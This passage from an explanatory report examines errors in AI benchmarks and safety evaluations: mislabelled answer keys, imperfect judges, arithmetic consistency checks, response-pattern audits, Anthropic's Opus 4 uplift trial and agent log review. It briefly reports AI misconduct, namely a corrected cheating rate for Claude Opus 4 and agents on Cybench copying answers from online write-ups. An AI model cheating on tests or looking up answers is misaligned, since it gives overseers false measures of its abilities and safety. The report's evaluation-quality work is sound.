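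Zhou and colleagues also suspect that BIRD's hidden test set contains similar errors. They compared the order of 30 leading systems on the public and hidden sets using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half. Their noise calculation predicted a tau of 0.41, but the actual value was 0.66. Similar errors in both sets could explain the closer match, but so could an overestimate of the noise, which is likely because the calculation uses the largest possible effect for every flawed question.

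*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* tested 16 systems on 100 random BIRD questions, before and after correcting 48 of them. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. Scores rose by about eight points on average, but the gains varied so much between systems that the ranking changed.

A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. GSR's score rose slightly, but it dropped from fourth to thirteenth because other systems improved more. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, another measure of their agreement, was only 0.32, weak enough that it could be due to chance. The sample's uncorrected ranking agreed well with the ranking on the full set (0.85), so the sample was typical.

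Some of the rankings changed because systems had matched wrong answer keys at different rates. CHESS went from fail to pass on 12 questions when the team corrected only the query stored as the key. In five of these, the annotators had left out an instruction that stops a query from counting the same thing twice. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same omission as the annotators on two questions and lost both marks when the team fixed the key.

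The study probably overstates the effect of wrong answer keys alone. The team also rewrote 19 questions, so some systems may have gained from clearer wording. With only 100 questions, each worth a full point, a few answers can move a system several places.

### Image benchmarks

A benchmark can have almost as many flawed items as BIRD and still keep its ranking of models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo, 2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model failed to recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half the images come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. Of the ImageNet images that Guo could check, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers.

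How the makers chose the images helps explain this. In ImageNet's full validation set, 11.1% of labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 models in one group got wrong. Guo's measurement supports the concern that the similar filter behind Humanity's Last Exam collected wrong answer keys.

Guo re-scored 103 models, accepting an answer only if it named an object that people had found in the image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance. The model gained marks on 26% of the images it had previously got wrong and lost them on 13% of those it had previously got right, where the old label had named something that wasn't in the image. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a score can stay stable even when many of the marks behind it are wrong.

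The ranking also changed little. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, so about 3.5% of pairs of models swapped order, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. On a sample from the whole benchmark, tau was 0.90, so about 5% of pairs swapped. That second result is based partly on AI judges that missed about a third of the wrong labels, so the actual change may be larger.

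ImageNet-Hard and BIRD have similar error rates, so the error rate alone cannot explain why the ImageNet-Hard ranking changed much less than BIRD's. The image study used thousands of pictures, which reduces the effect of chance, and its 103 models probably differ more in ability than BIRD's 16 systems. BIRD's annotators also repeated certain mistakes, which only some of the systems made too.

### Judge errors and rare failures

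Let p be the true share of harmful responses in a safety test. The judge correctly flags a share of them, the true-positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags a share of the harmless ones, the false-positive rate (FPR). The observed rate of harm is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The observed rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, which is almost three times the true rate. About 69% of the flagged responses are harmless.

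Catching more harmful responses would not help, since a true-positive rate of 100% would raise the observed rate to 3.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would lower it to 1.1%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, reached the same conclusion about content moderation at Pinterest. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

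With the rates above, the judge overestimates the share of harmful responses when the true share is below one in six and underestimates it when the true share is higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones.

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, the gaps between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. A second model with a true rate of 0.5% would score 2.4%, so the first would look about a fifth more harmful when it is twice as harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) relies on the ranking being preserved. Its judge passes 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so even a perfectly safe system would appear to fail more than a third of the time. The benchmark therefore grades each system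 against a fixed reference and warns readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise.

That approach fails if the judge's error rate differs between models, and when failures are rare, a small difference is enough. Suppose the first model's true rate of harm is 1% and a rival's is 2%. The two will look equally safe if the judge's false-positive rate is 2% on the first model's responses and 1.1% on the rival's. That difference of 0.9 points hides a one-point lead, whereas wrong keys at a 5% error rate needed a difference of 19 points. The difference can be smaller here because the false-positive rate applies to nearly every response, while wrong keys affect only one item in twenty.

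### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this recovers the true 1%, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. If the tester assumes 2% and the real rate is 1.5% or 2.5%, the corrected figure is 0.4% or 1.6%, respectively. To measure a 2% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point, people would need to check about 3,000 harmless responses.

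Published error rates can be wrong too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which tests how the tense and language of a request affect a model's safeguards, compared its judge with human labels on 270 responses. It reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. Those figures match 10 and 26 out of all 270 responses, but a false-positive rate should be a share of the harmless responses only, and a false-negative rate a share of the harmful ones. The paper's other figures imply that the judge flagged about 13% of harmless responses and missed about 13% of harmful ones. If 1% of responses were harmful, the judge would flag 4.6% of all responses at the published rates, but about 14% at the recalculated ones.

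The human labels behind such rates also contain mistakes. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers did a blind recheck of 84 responses on which the judge and the original human label disagreed, and they agreed with the judge on 18. They found that 16 of the 74 apparent misses were not harmful and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms were harmful. The reviewers did not recheck responses on which the judge and the first labeller agreed.

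No formula helps if an insensitive judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-facing agents, the judge found no failures in one set of conversations. A reader who sees only that zero cannot tell whether failures were rare or the judge missed them.

When a grader marks few responses as harmful, its false-positive rate must be low, but it may still have missed many harmful responses. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic used an automatic grader on responses to tens of thousands of harmful requests. The grader marked 1.57% of Opus 4's responses as harmful, compared with 0.35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Its false-positive rate on the Sonnet responses therefore cannot have been much above 0.35%. If the same limit applied to Opus 4, false alarms would account for at most about a fifth of its 1.57%.

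### Safety limits and imperfect judges

Judge errors can change a decision when a developer compares the observed rate with a fixed limit. If the limit is harmful responses on 2% of prompts, the model with a true rate of 1% would fail because its observed rate is 2.9%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit instead of the score. A limit of α on the true rate becomes a limit of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α on the observed rate, or 3.76% here. The method then lowers the converted limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so that an unsafe model has only a small chance of passing.

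That allowance can decide whether a model passes. With 10,000 judged responses, a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, and human labels on 100 harmful and 500 harmless responses, the limit falls to 2.7% and the model fails. With 1,000 labelled harmless responses instead of 500, the tester has a better estimate of the judge's error rates, so the limit is just under 3.0% and the same model passes.

### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

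Anthropic's card for Opus 4 reports a controlled trial in which a small error could have moved a result across a safety limit. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Experts at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the control group averaged 25%. Anthropic divides the first average by the second to get the "uplift", which it reports as 2.53 (the rounded averages give 2.52). It considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or above.

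Uplift is the other group's average divided by the control average, so a small change in the control average has a large effect. With the other group at 63%, the uplift reaches 2.8 if the control average is 22.5% instead of 25%. Nothing suggests that such an error happened, but one person's wrong score could account for the difference. In a group of ten, the score would have to be off by 25 points, for example if someone had typed 35% for a plan that earned 10%. In a group of eight, 20 points would be enough.

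Chance could easily have had the same effect. The card lists both averages with "plus or minus 13 points". If that is the standard deviation across ten people, the control average has a standard error of about four points, well above the 2.5 points needed to cross the limit.

The grading scheme had an even larger effect. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of about 2.1, which fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its scheme. The drop of almost 0.6 came from a rule change, not a bookkeeping error, but it is twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the limit.

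Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out the need for its stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it applied them. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes this as a precaution. A correction to 2.8 or slightly above would therefore not have changed Anthropic's decision, but it could have changed that of a developer that relied on the limit alone.

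Other results also supported the stricter safeguards. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the 0.80 threshold at which Anthropic considers a result evidence for ASL-3. An error of about 0.04 would have moved that score into the uncertain range. Because Anthropic considered several tests together, a mistake in any one was less likely to decide the outcome.

Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time under the ordinary safeguards, had much more room for error. Participants who used it scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 over the control average of 25%. For the uplift to reach 2.8, the control average would have had to fall to 15%. In a group of ten, that would take mistakes totaling 100 percentage points, all in the same direction.

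## Automatic checks for inconsistent results and suspect items

Published scores have to obey simple arithmetic, so a program can check them for errors. It can also search the record of which models passed which items, where a wrong answer key tends to leave a recognisable pattern. Neither check requires running a model again, so both take little computation. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from psychology, medical imaging and tests of general ability, though two studies of response patterns also covered safety items.

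### Scores that cannot exist

A model that attempts each of 50 pass-or-fail tasks once cannot score 73%, because 36 passes make 72% and 37 make 74%. An average of two runs can be 73%, for example if the model passes 36 tasks in one run and 37 in the other.

Nick Brown and James Heathers turned this observation into the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which asks whether whole-number data could have produced a printed average. For a benchmark with N items and R runs, a score s rounded to the nearest u is possible only if some whole number of passes k satisfies

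|k/(N × R) − s| ≤ u/2

The test works best on small benchmarks. With 50 tasks and one run, about half of whole percentages are impossible, so the test would catch about half of random errors. With 200 prompts and scores printed to one decimal place, about 80% of wrong values are impossible. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, every score to one decimal place is possible, so the test can't catch any errors.

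In the invented refusal test from the first section, GRIM would catch one of the five slips. The mistyped 90.2% would need 180.4 passes out of 200. The other four wrong scores (91.5%, 87.0%, 88.0% and 92.5%) match a whole number of passes.

GRIM can also raise false alarms. In the same invented test, eight failed calls left 192 valid responses and a correct score of 91.7%, which looks impossible if you assume 200 responses. Truncated scores can also trigger false alarms. The HAL leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.5 a hand-corrected score of 95.5% on what appear to be 45 tasks. Passing 43 of them gives 95.56%, which rounds to 95.6%, so a strict check would reject a score that had only been truncated to one decimal place.

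The statcheck program applies the same idea to p-values. For example, a chi-squared statistic of 2.89 with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.089, so statcheck would flag an article that reported 0.04. The program needs results in the standard format of psychology journals, which computer scientists rarely use, so it helps little with benchmarks directly.

### Checking several scores together with mlscorecheck

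Kovács and Fazekas (2023) built *mlscorecheck* to check machine-learning results. A user enters the published scores, their number of decimal places and a description of the experiment, and the program searches for counts of right and wrong answers that would produce all the scores at once.

In one example, a classifier sorts 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases and gets 81 and 850 of them right. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its sensitivity (the share of positive cases it finds) is 0.81, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, is 0.4894. If the accuracy is printed as 0.8474, the program reports an inconsistency, because 932 correct answers would give 0.8473, just outside the program's rounding allowance, and 933 would give 0.8482. When a paper reports averages over several parts of a dataset, there are too many combinations to list,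 so the program uses integer programming, a method of solving equations in whole numbers.

A safety tester could use this approach on a judge's published error rates. It would probably have caught the error in the previous section's study, which divided its judge's false alarms by all 270 responses instead of only the harmless ones, because the resulting rates do not fit the paper's other figures. It would also catch the averaging error in the invented test if the table listed results by category. Passing 90% of 120 harmful prompts and 95% of 80 harmless ones gives an overall pass rate of 92.0%, not 92.5%.

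Kovács and Fazekas call the evidence from a failed check "indisputable", but that holds only if the user has described the experiment correctly, including which items counted and how many runs went into each average.

### How often machine-learning papers fail

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) examined 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They found 262 inconsistent results, about 15% of those reported in enough detail to check. One paper accounted for 165 of the 262, according to *A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction* (2019), which covers the same papers.

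Counting papers avoids that distortion. Of the 35 papers with enough detail to check, 16 (46%) had at least one inconsistent result. The study's headline figure of 22 of 49 also counts six papers whose only fault was running many significance tests without adjusting the threshold, which is a weak method, not a bookkeeping error. The study also has an inconsistency of its own. It reports in one place that 22 of the 35 checkable papers had errors, but its table lists three of those 22 among the 14 papers that could not be checked.

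Some of the 262 may be false alarms. Kovács and Fazekas warn that DConfusion, the tool Shepperd and colleagues used, does not account for averaging, so it could reject a correct average, just as a naive check rejects 73% on 50 tasks.

Other fields have similar rates. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible mean in 36 of 71 psychology articles. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later audit by Fazekas and Kovács found inconsistent scores in about 30 of 100 highly cited papers on medical imaging. Its own audit of 101 papers found 427 problems and only one paper without any, but it counted weak designs and missing details, so it does not measure arithmetic errors.

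A failed check can also reveal a flaw that a whole field shares. Kovács and Fazekas examined more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images and traced many inconsistencies to the way researchers treated the area outside the round field of view. The flaw biased the ranking of methods in almost all the papers.

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI safety papers fail these checks. The rates above come from papers that report several related scores for each result, whereas many safety benchmarks report a single pass rate, which leaves less to check.

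### The "Fantastic Bugs" study

Checking the arithmetic of published scores cannot reveal a wrong answer key, because the score is calculated correctly from the wrong marks. Truong and colleagues looked for items with wrong answer keys by analysing the responses, using methods that exam boards apply to human test-takers.

They start from an assumption that most leaderboards already make, which is that a model's total score captures everything its answers reveal about its ability. If so, the benchmark measures a single ability, and the chance that a model answers an item correctly depends only on the gap between its ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, z:

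p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Under this formula, known as the Rasch model, an AI model that gets one item right is more likely to get any other item right. No two items should therefore correlate negatively, and each item should correlate positively with the total score. An incorrect answer key breaks this pattern because capable models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while some weaker models happen to give the answer in the key.

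Suppose 80 models answer a sound item and a suspect one.

| | Suspect item: marked right | Suspect item: marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound item: marked right | 15 | 45 |
| Sound item: marked wrong | 10 | 10 |

The correlation is negative because it has the same sign as 15 × 10 − 45 × 10 = −300. Models that did well on the sound item did worse on the suspect one.

Truong and colleagues calculated three statistics for each item. The first is its average tetrachoric correlation with all the others, which treats each pass or fail as a result above or below a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale. The second, the scalability coefficient, compares the item's links to other items with what chance would produce. The third is the item's correlation with the total score. They tested these statistics on 997 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K, 88 of which Vendrow's team had already judged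 faulty. Each statistic flagged many of the faulty questions early, after which the number found levelled off. The three flagged partly different questions.

For the main test on nine benchmarks, the team used average tetrachoric correlation to choose 50 items from each for experts to review. The reviewers included two medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and one of the creators of AIR-Bench, the only safety benchmark in the group. On the benchmark with the highest rate of confirmed flaws, they found flaws in 42 of the 50 items, or 84%.

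AIR-Bench also had flaws other than misunderstood slang. One prompt, listed under negative stereotyping, is a question in heavy dialect about how a family restaurant in Mumbai could keep its accounts digitally. The scorer passes any response that recommends consulting a professional. Other prompts had been cut off because they were too long.

Many of the flaws in GSM8K were in the scoring program. People found about 30 of the first 100 questions faulty, and the published percentages correspond to 28 grading faults, one ambiguous question and one wrong answer key. In one case the program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although prices in the question had two decimal places. OpenAI's o1 model also reviewed the 100 questions, and 98% of those it flagged were faulty.

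Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. Leading models make so few mistakes on this test that a few marks can change a model's rank substantially. Grading faults are a likely cause of the jump, since a model that habitually writes "$7.00" loses marks for formatting that other models don't lose.

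Two summaries of the study contain errors, and arithmetic would catch only one of them. Stanford AI Lab gives GSM8K's error rate as up to 5%, "a total of 88 questions", but 88 of 997 is 8.8%. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) applies the 5% to benchmarks instead of questions, and reports that as many as one benchmark in twenty is invalid. No calculation would reveal this second error, because the number is plausible and has only been applied to the wrong thing.

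### Item response theory

The Rasch model belongs to a family of methods called item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. Land and Bikel used a more flexible member of the family in their May 2026 audit of seven benchmarks, with responses from 114 models. Their formula for the chance that a model matches the stored answer is

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

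Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, which is about 25% when guessing among four options. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. On a sound item the ceiling should be close to 100%, however hard the item is. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often and the ceiling drops.

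Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items that fitted the overall ordering. They then fitted two curves to each of 19,164 items, one with the ceiling fixed at 100% and one with it fixed at zero, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. They flagged the 874 items described in the first section because the falling curve fitted the responses better, and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

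GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the top 200 flagged items to be mislabelled, after weighing arguments from other models on both sides. That figure leaves out items with no clear best answer. Land and Bikel also read the strongest flags themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes defended the answer key when the item was a matter of taste. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but its verdicts could still share biases with the remaining models.

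A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, did almost as well, with 91.5% in the top 200. A benchmark team without a statistician could therefore get most of the benefit by counting these disagreements.

The number of models matters more than the choice between these methods. Accuracy among the top 100 flagged items stayed at 97% with half the models, but fell to 90% with 29 models and to 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. AIR-Bench had 41 models, and FAR.AI's security leaderboard covers only four.

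### Labels copied from older datasets

Several of the benchmarks Land and Bikel examined are preference benchmarks. Developers use them to choose judges and reward models, which score responses during training. The makers of these benchmarks often took questions and answers from older datasets without rechecking them.

One error arose in MMLU-Pro and spread to JudgeBench, a test of AI judges. The question is how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path after the hawk drops it from 180 metres. In the original dataset, SciBench, the answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a question with ten options and marked 198.7 metres as correct. JudgeBench copied the MMLU-Pro key and asked judges to choose between responses of 198.7 and 202.7. Both are wrong, but a judge gets credit for choosing 198.7.

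In one GSM8K question, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The stored answer is 150 instead of 240. The mistake carried over to a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, which doesn't list 240 as an option. One wrong label in RM-Bench becomes several, because the benchmark produces several versions of each pair of responses in different styles and gives them all the original label.

The audit also covered the safety sections of three preference benchmarks, RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The published counts add up to 164 flags among 3,158 safety items, or 5.2%, compared with 4.6% for the whole audit. The question in one item is why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The response labeled as better invents a hip-hop slur to explain the phrase, while the other response points out that the question makes no sense.

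Some of the 874 flags reflect flaws in a benchmark's labeling rule rather than bookkeeping errors. In the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, where the audit flagged 32% of items, the benchmark pairs a very short "good" response with a long one that contains a planted flaw. The short response is sometimes a single sentence that doesn't do the task, but the rule still labels it "good".

The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label on 78% of the preference items that the audit flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may overlap with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them. By the algebra in the previous section, when 5% of labels are wrong, a 40-point gap in agreement with those labels is enough to overturn a true lead of about two points.

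### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Yue and Vance's MMLU audit, published on 1 December 2026, counted a key as disputed only if all twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and EconoTimes reports that the other six cases remained unresolved. MMLU-Redux had already caught 34 of the 63, so 29 were new.

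The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. One of the other two had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different answer on the other. Automatically replacing the keys with the models' answers would therefore have introduced at least one new error.

Checking for unanimous disagreement missed most of the errors that people had already found. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set, but all twelve models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, or 40%. If both reviews covered the same questions and found errors independently, the total number of wrong keys would be roughly 85 × 63 / 34, or 158, which is 2.9% of the 5,406 questions tested. The true number could well be higher, because both methods probably find the most obvious errors first.

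Land and Bikel read all 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the label. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste.

Correcting these items does not always change a ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and had Claude Opus 5.5 review 612 answer keys without seeing any model's answers. As a control, the sample included 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. Removing the 125 questions that Claude flagged raised every score by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two tied models.

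### When models share a mistake

Agreement among models is good evidence against a key only if they rarely make the same mistake. Let e be the share of wrong keys, u the chance that all the models agree on another answer when the key is wrong, and s the chance that they all make the same mistake when the key is right. The chance that a unanimous objection is correct is then

e × u / (e × u + (1 − e) × s)

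The MMLU results fit a test where about 3% of the keys are wrong (e), the models all find the right answer to about 40% of the miskeyed questions (u), and they all make the same mistake on about 0.1% of the others (s). With these values, an objection has a 93% chance of being correct. On a harder test with the same share of wrong keys, u might be only 20% and s might be 5%, which would lower that chance to 11%.

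Shared mistakes are common on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI-generated answers to each question with the answer key. When all eight agreed, they contradicted the key 13% to 22% of the time on three medical tests and 79% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of those keys may be faulty, but these conflicts make up 23% of all MedXpertQA questions, and so many keys are unlikely to be wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both misread an image question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance.

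Using models from different companies may not help much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges built on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The errors of a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. Twelve models from three companies therefore provide fewer than twelve independent judgments.

Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They treated the expert-written answer keys as correct and concluded that the strong models had probably converged on a tempting wrong option while the weak ones guessed. Response data alone cannot distinguish that from a wrong key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspect GPQA questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one.

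Questions that every model fails can also be ones on which people disagree. Guo found that in VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, 13% of all questions had an official answer that at most three of ten annotators had given. Among the questions that every model failed, the share was 53%.

One possible remedy is to ask the question again with evidence against the shared answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, this overturned 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers and only 3% to 6% of correct ones. The difference helps rank suspect items for review, but most of the wrong answers remained.

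### Safety tests with more than one trait

A refusal test measures at least two things: whether a model declines harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. If the models in a study differ only in how readily they refuse, the cautious ones pass more of the harmful prompts and fail more of the harmless ones. In the invented test, each harmless prompt would then correlate positively with the other 79 harmless prompts and negatively, with equal strength, with the 120 harmful prompts. Its average correlation would be negative, so the "Fantastic Bugs" method would flag all 80 harmless prompts as suspect even if every label were right.

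Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that measures several abilities can produce negative correlations even without any flaw. Screening the harmful and harmless prompts separately would solve the problem in this example. The problem is harder to solve when nobody knows in advance which traits a test combines, or when greater ability makes a model less safe, as it might in a test of whether a model can carry out hidden instructions.

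Response patterns also reveal some wrong safety labels better than others. If an annotator marks "How do I kill a Python process?" as harmful, every sensible model will answer it and lose the point, so the prompt stands out. If an annotator marks a harmful request as harmless and every model complies, they all pass and the prompt doesn't stand out. The second error is more dangerous because it hides unsafe behaviour.

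Land and Bikel removed 1,822 items from their audit before fitting their curves, nearly all because the models agreed with one another. About half were safety items, although safety items made up only a fifth of the total. Most of the agreement was probably justified, but their method could not test it.

### Which errors each check would catch

The table applies the checks to errors from earlier stages.

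| Error | Arithmetic on published scores | Response patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | No | Often, if strong models agree on another answer |
| Harmful prompt with a "harmless" label, which every model answers | No | No |
| Scorer rejects "$7.00" on some questions | No | Often |
| Scorer misreads every refusal from one model | No | No, the model just looks weak |
| Unscored agent episodes stored as zeros | No | Unlikely, but the graded fraction would show it |
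| Model calls counted twice in the cost | No | No, but the usage ratio would show it |
| Wrong way of averaging categories | Yes, if the table gives each category's size and score | No |
| Mistyped score | Sometimes, on small benchmarks | No |
| Unwanted penalty in METR's curve fitting | No | No |
| Chart with the wrong model's name | No | No |

Automatic checks can miss a serious error. Anthropic corrected the cheating rate for Claude Opus 4 from 5% to 19%, but an arithmetic check would not have caught the original error, because both rates are plausible and the original caption agreed with the 5% rate. Anthropic corrected the table but not the caption. A program could have caught that mismatch, but only after the more serious error had been fixed.

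Someone also has to act on the flags. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind "Fantastic Bugs", told Stanford HAI that most benchmark makers agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

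## Independent re-scoring and records of where results came from

Re-scoring the stored responses might have revealed the wrong cheating rate in the Claude Opus 4 system card, an error that automatic checks would have missed. How far back an outsider can trace a result depends on what the developer kept and released. Most evidence on such checks comes from general tests of AI agents, but recent agreements that let outside assessors into AI companies concern safety tests directly.

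### Four levels of checking

The easiest check is for an outsider to run the stored outputs through the developer's released scoring code and compare the result with the published figure. A mismatch suggests a copying mistake or a figure that came from another version of the code. But the results can match even when the code has bugs, because re-running it repeats them. Anyone who re-ran METR's analysis code before March 2026, for example, would have got the same inflated time horizons.

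Re-scoring the stored outputs with fresh code can expose such bugs, provided the new programmer works from the written rules, not the old program. Liu audited HAL from its stored logs, then recalculated the figures with independently written code. Re-scoring can't recover anything the log left out, such as the decimals the DROP software cut off.

Re-running the model creates new outputs, so it can reveal dropped connections, wrong settings or a mislabelled model. It is expensive, adds random variation, and becomes impossible once a provider withdraws the model. Re-labelling means working out the correct answers or labels again, as the MMLU-Redux annotators did. It is the only level that deals directly with wrong answer keys, but it takes expert time and access to the items.

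The table applies the four levels to the errors in the invented refusal test, assuming that whoever re-runs the model uses the released scorer.

| Slip | Re-run the released code | Re-score with fresh code | Re-run the model | Re-label the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt labelled harmful | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Scorer misreads curly apostrophes | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
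| Script counts failed calls as failures | Missed | Found | Perhaps | Missed |
| Wrong way of averaging | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Mistyped score | Found | Found | Unlikely | Missed |

Re-scoring saved outputs with newly written code finds four of the five errors without calling the model again, so where the outputs were saved, this check probably finds the most for the effort. Re-running the model is a poor way to find small errors. With 200 prompts and a pass rate of 92%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, which would easily hide the 1.8-point difference between the true 92.0% and the mistyped 90.2%.

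A newly written scorer can have bugs too. When two scorers give the same output different scores, at least one is wrong, and someone has to read the output to find out which.

### Reading the logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, tried this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs from 13 models. They measured the share of tasks that an agent passes on all five attempts. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, and used these to write instructions for reviewers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key. Finally, people checked every task.

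Reviewers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight had errors in the database, the tools or the scorer. One tool was supposed to upgrade a passenger's cabin but changed only the price. The other eight had ambiguous instructions, such as a reference to a "wasted" certificate with no definition of the term. The first two groups, which make up 17 tasks or 34% of the total, are bookkeeping errors or close to it.

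Removing the 25 faulty tasks, which were half of the test, raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing half of a test can at most double the score, and it nearly does so whenever agents fail almost all of the removed tasks. The two averages imply that agents consistently passed only 1.6% of them. Because the team had used low pass rates to guide its search, some of the rise was built into the method. The specific fault that the team recorded for each task is stronger evidence that the tasks were faulty than the rise in the score.

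Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing that a separate team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. The two teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance, so careful reviewers can agree on most faults, though not all.

The models found nearly everything the people did but raised many more false alarms. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks and flagged 12 others that the people considered sound. Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine. The catch rates may be too high, because the people could see the models' flags when they judged the tasks.

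The models also had instructions to skip any run the benchmark had marked as a pass, so this review could find only errors that make an agent look worse. That suits a test of hacking ability, where an unfair failure hides a danger, but reviewers of a refusal test would have to read the passes too.

Log reviews have found several such faults in tests of dangerous abilities. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at UK AISI who found that a cybersecurity test was counting refusals as failures, which made the models look less capable of hacking than they were. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, raised performance on another cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages. On Cybench, some agents found the answers in write-ups on the internet, which inflated their scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses all 40 Cybench challenges as its worked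 example and treats log review as quality control, to check whether the test worked as intended.

One objection to having a model read an agent's log is that the log can run to a million tokens, which makes reading it expensive. The model may also make the same kinds of mistake as any other judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that the judge reads each log only a few times. This is convincing for a first pass, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were false alarms, so people still have to make the final decision.

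### Missing runs and changed rules

A reviewer can read only the runs that someone kept. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 popular code repositories, including testing software, benchmarks and programs for training agents, handle runs that crash, time out or produce an unreadable answer. (This is a different Liu from the one who audited HAL.) None of the repositories reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

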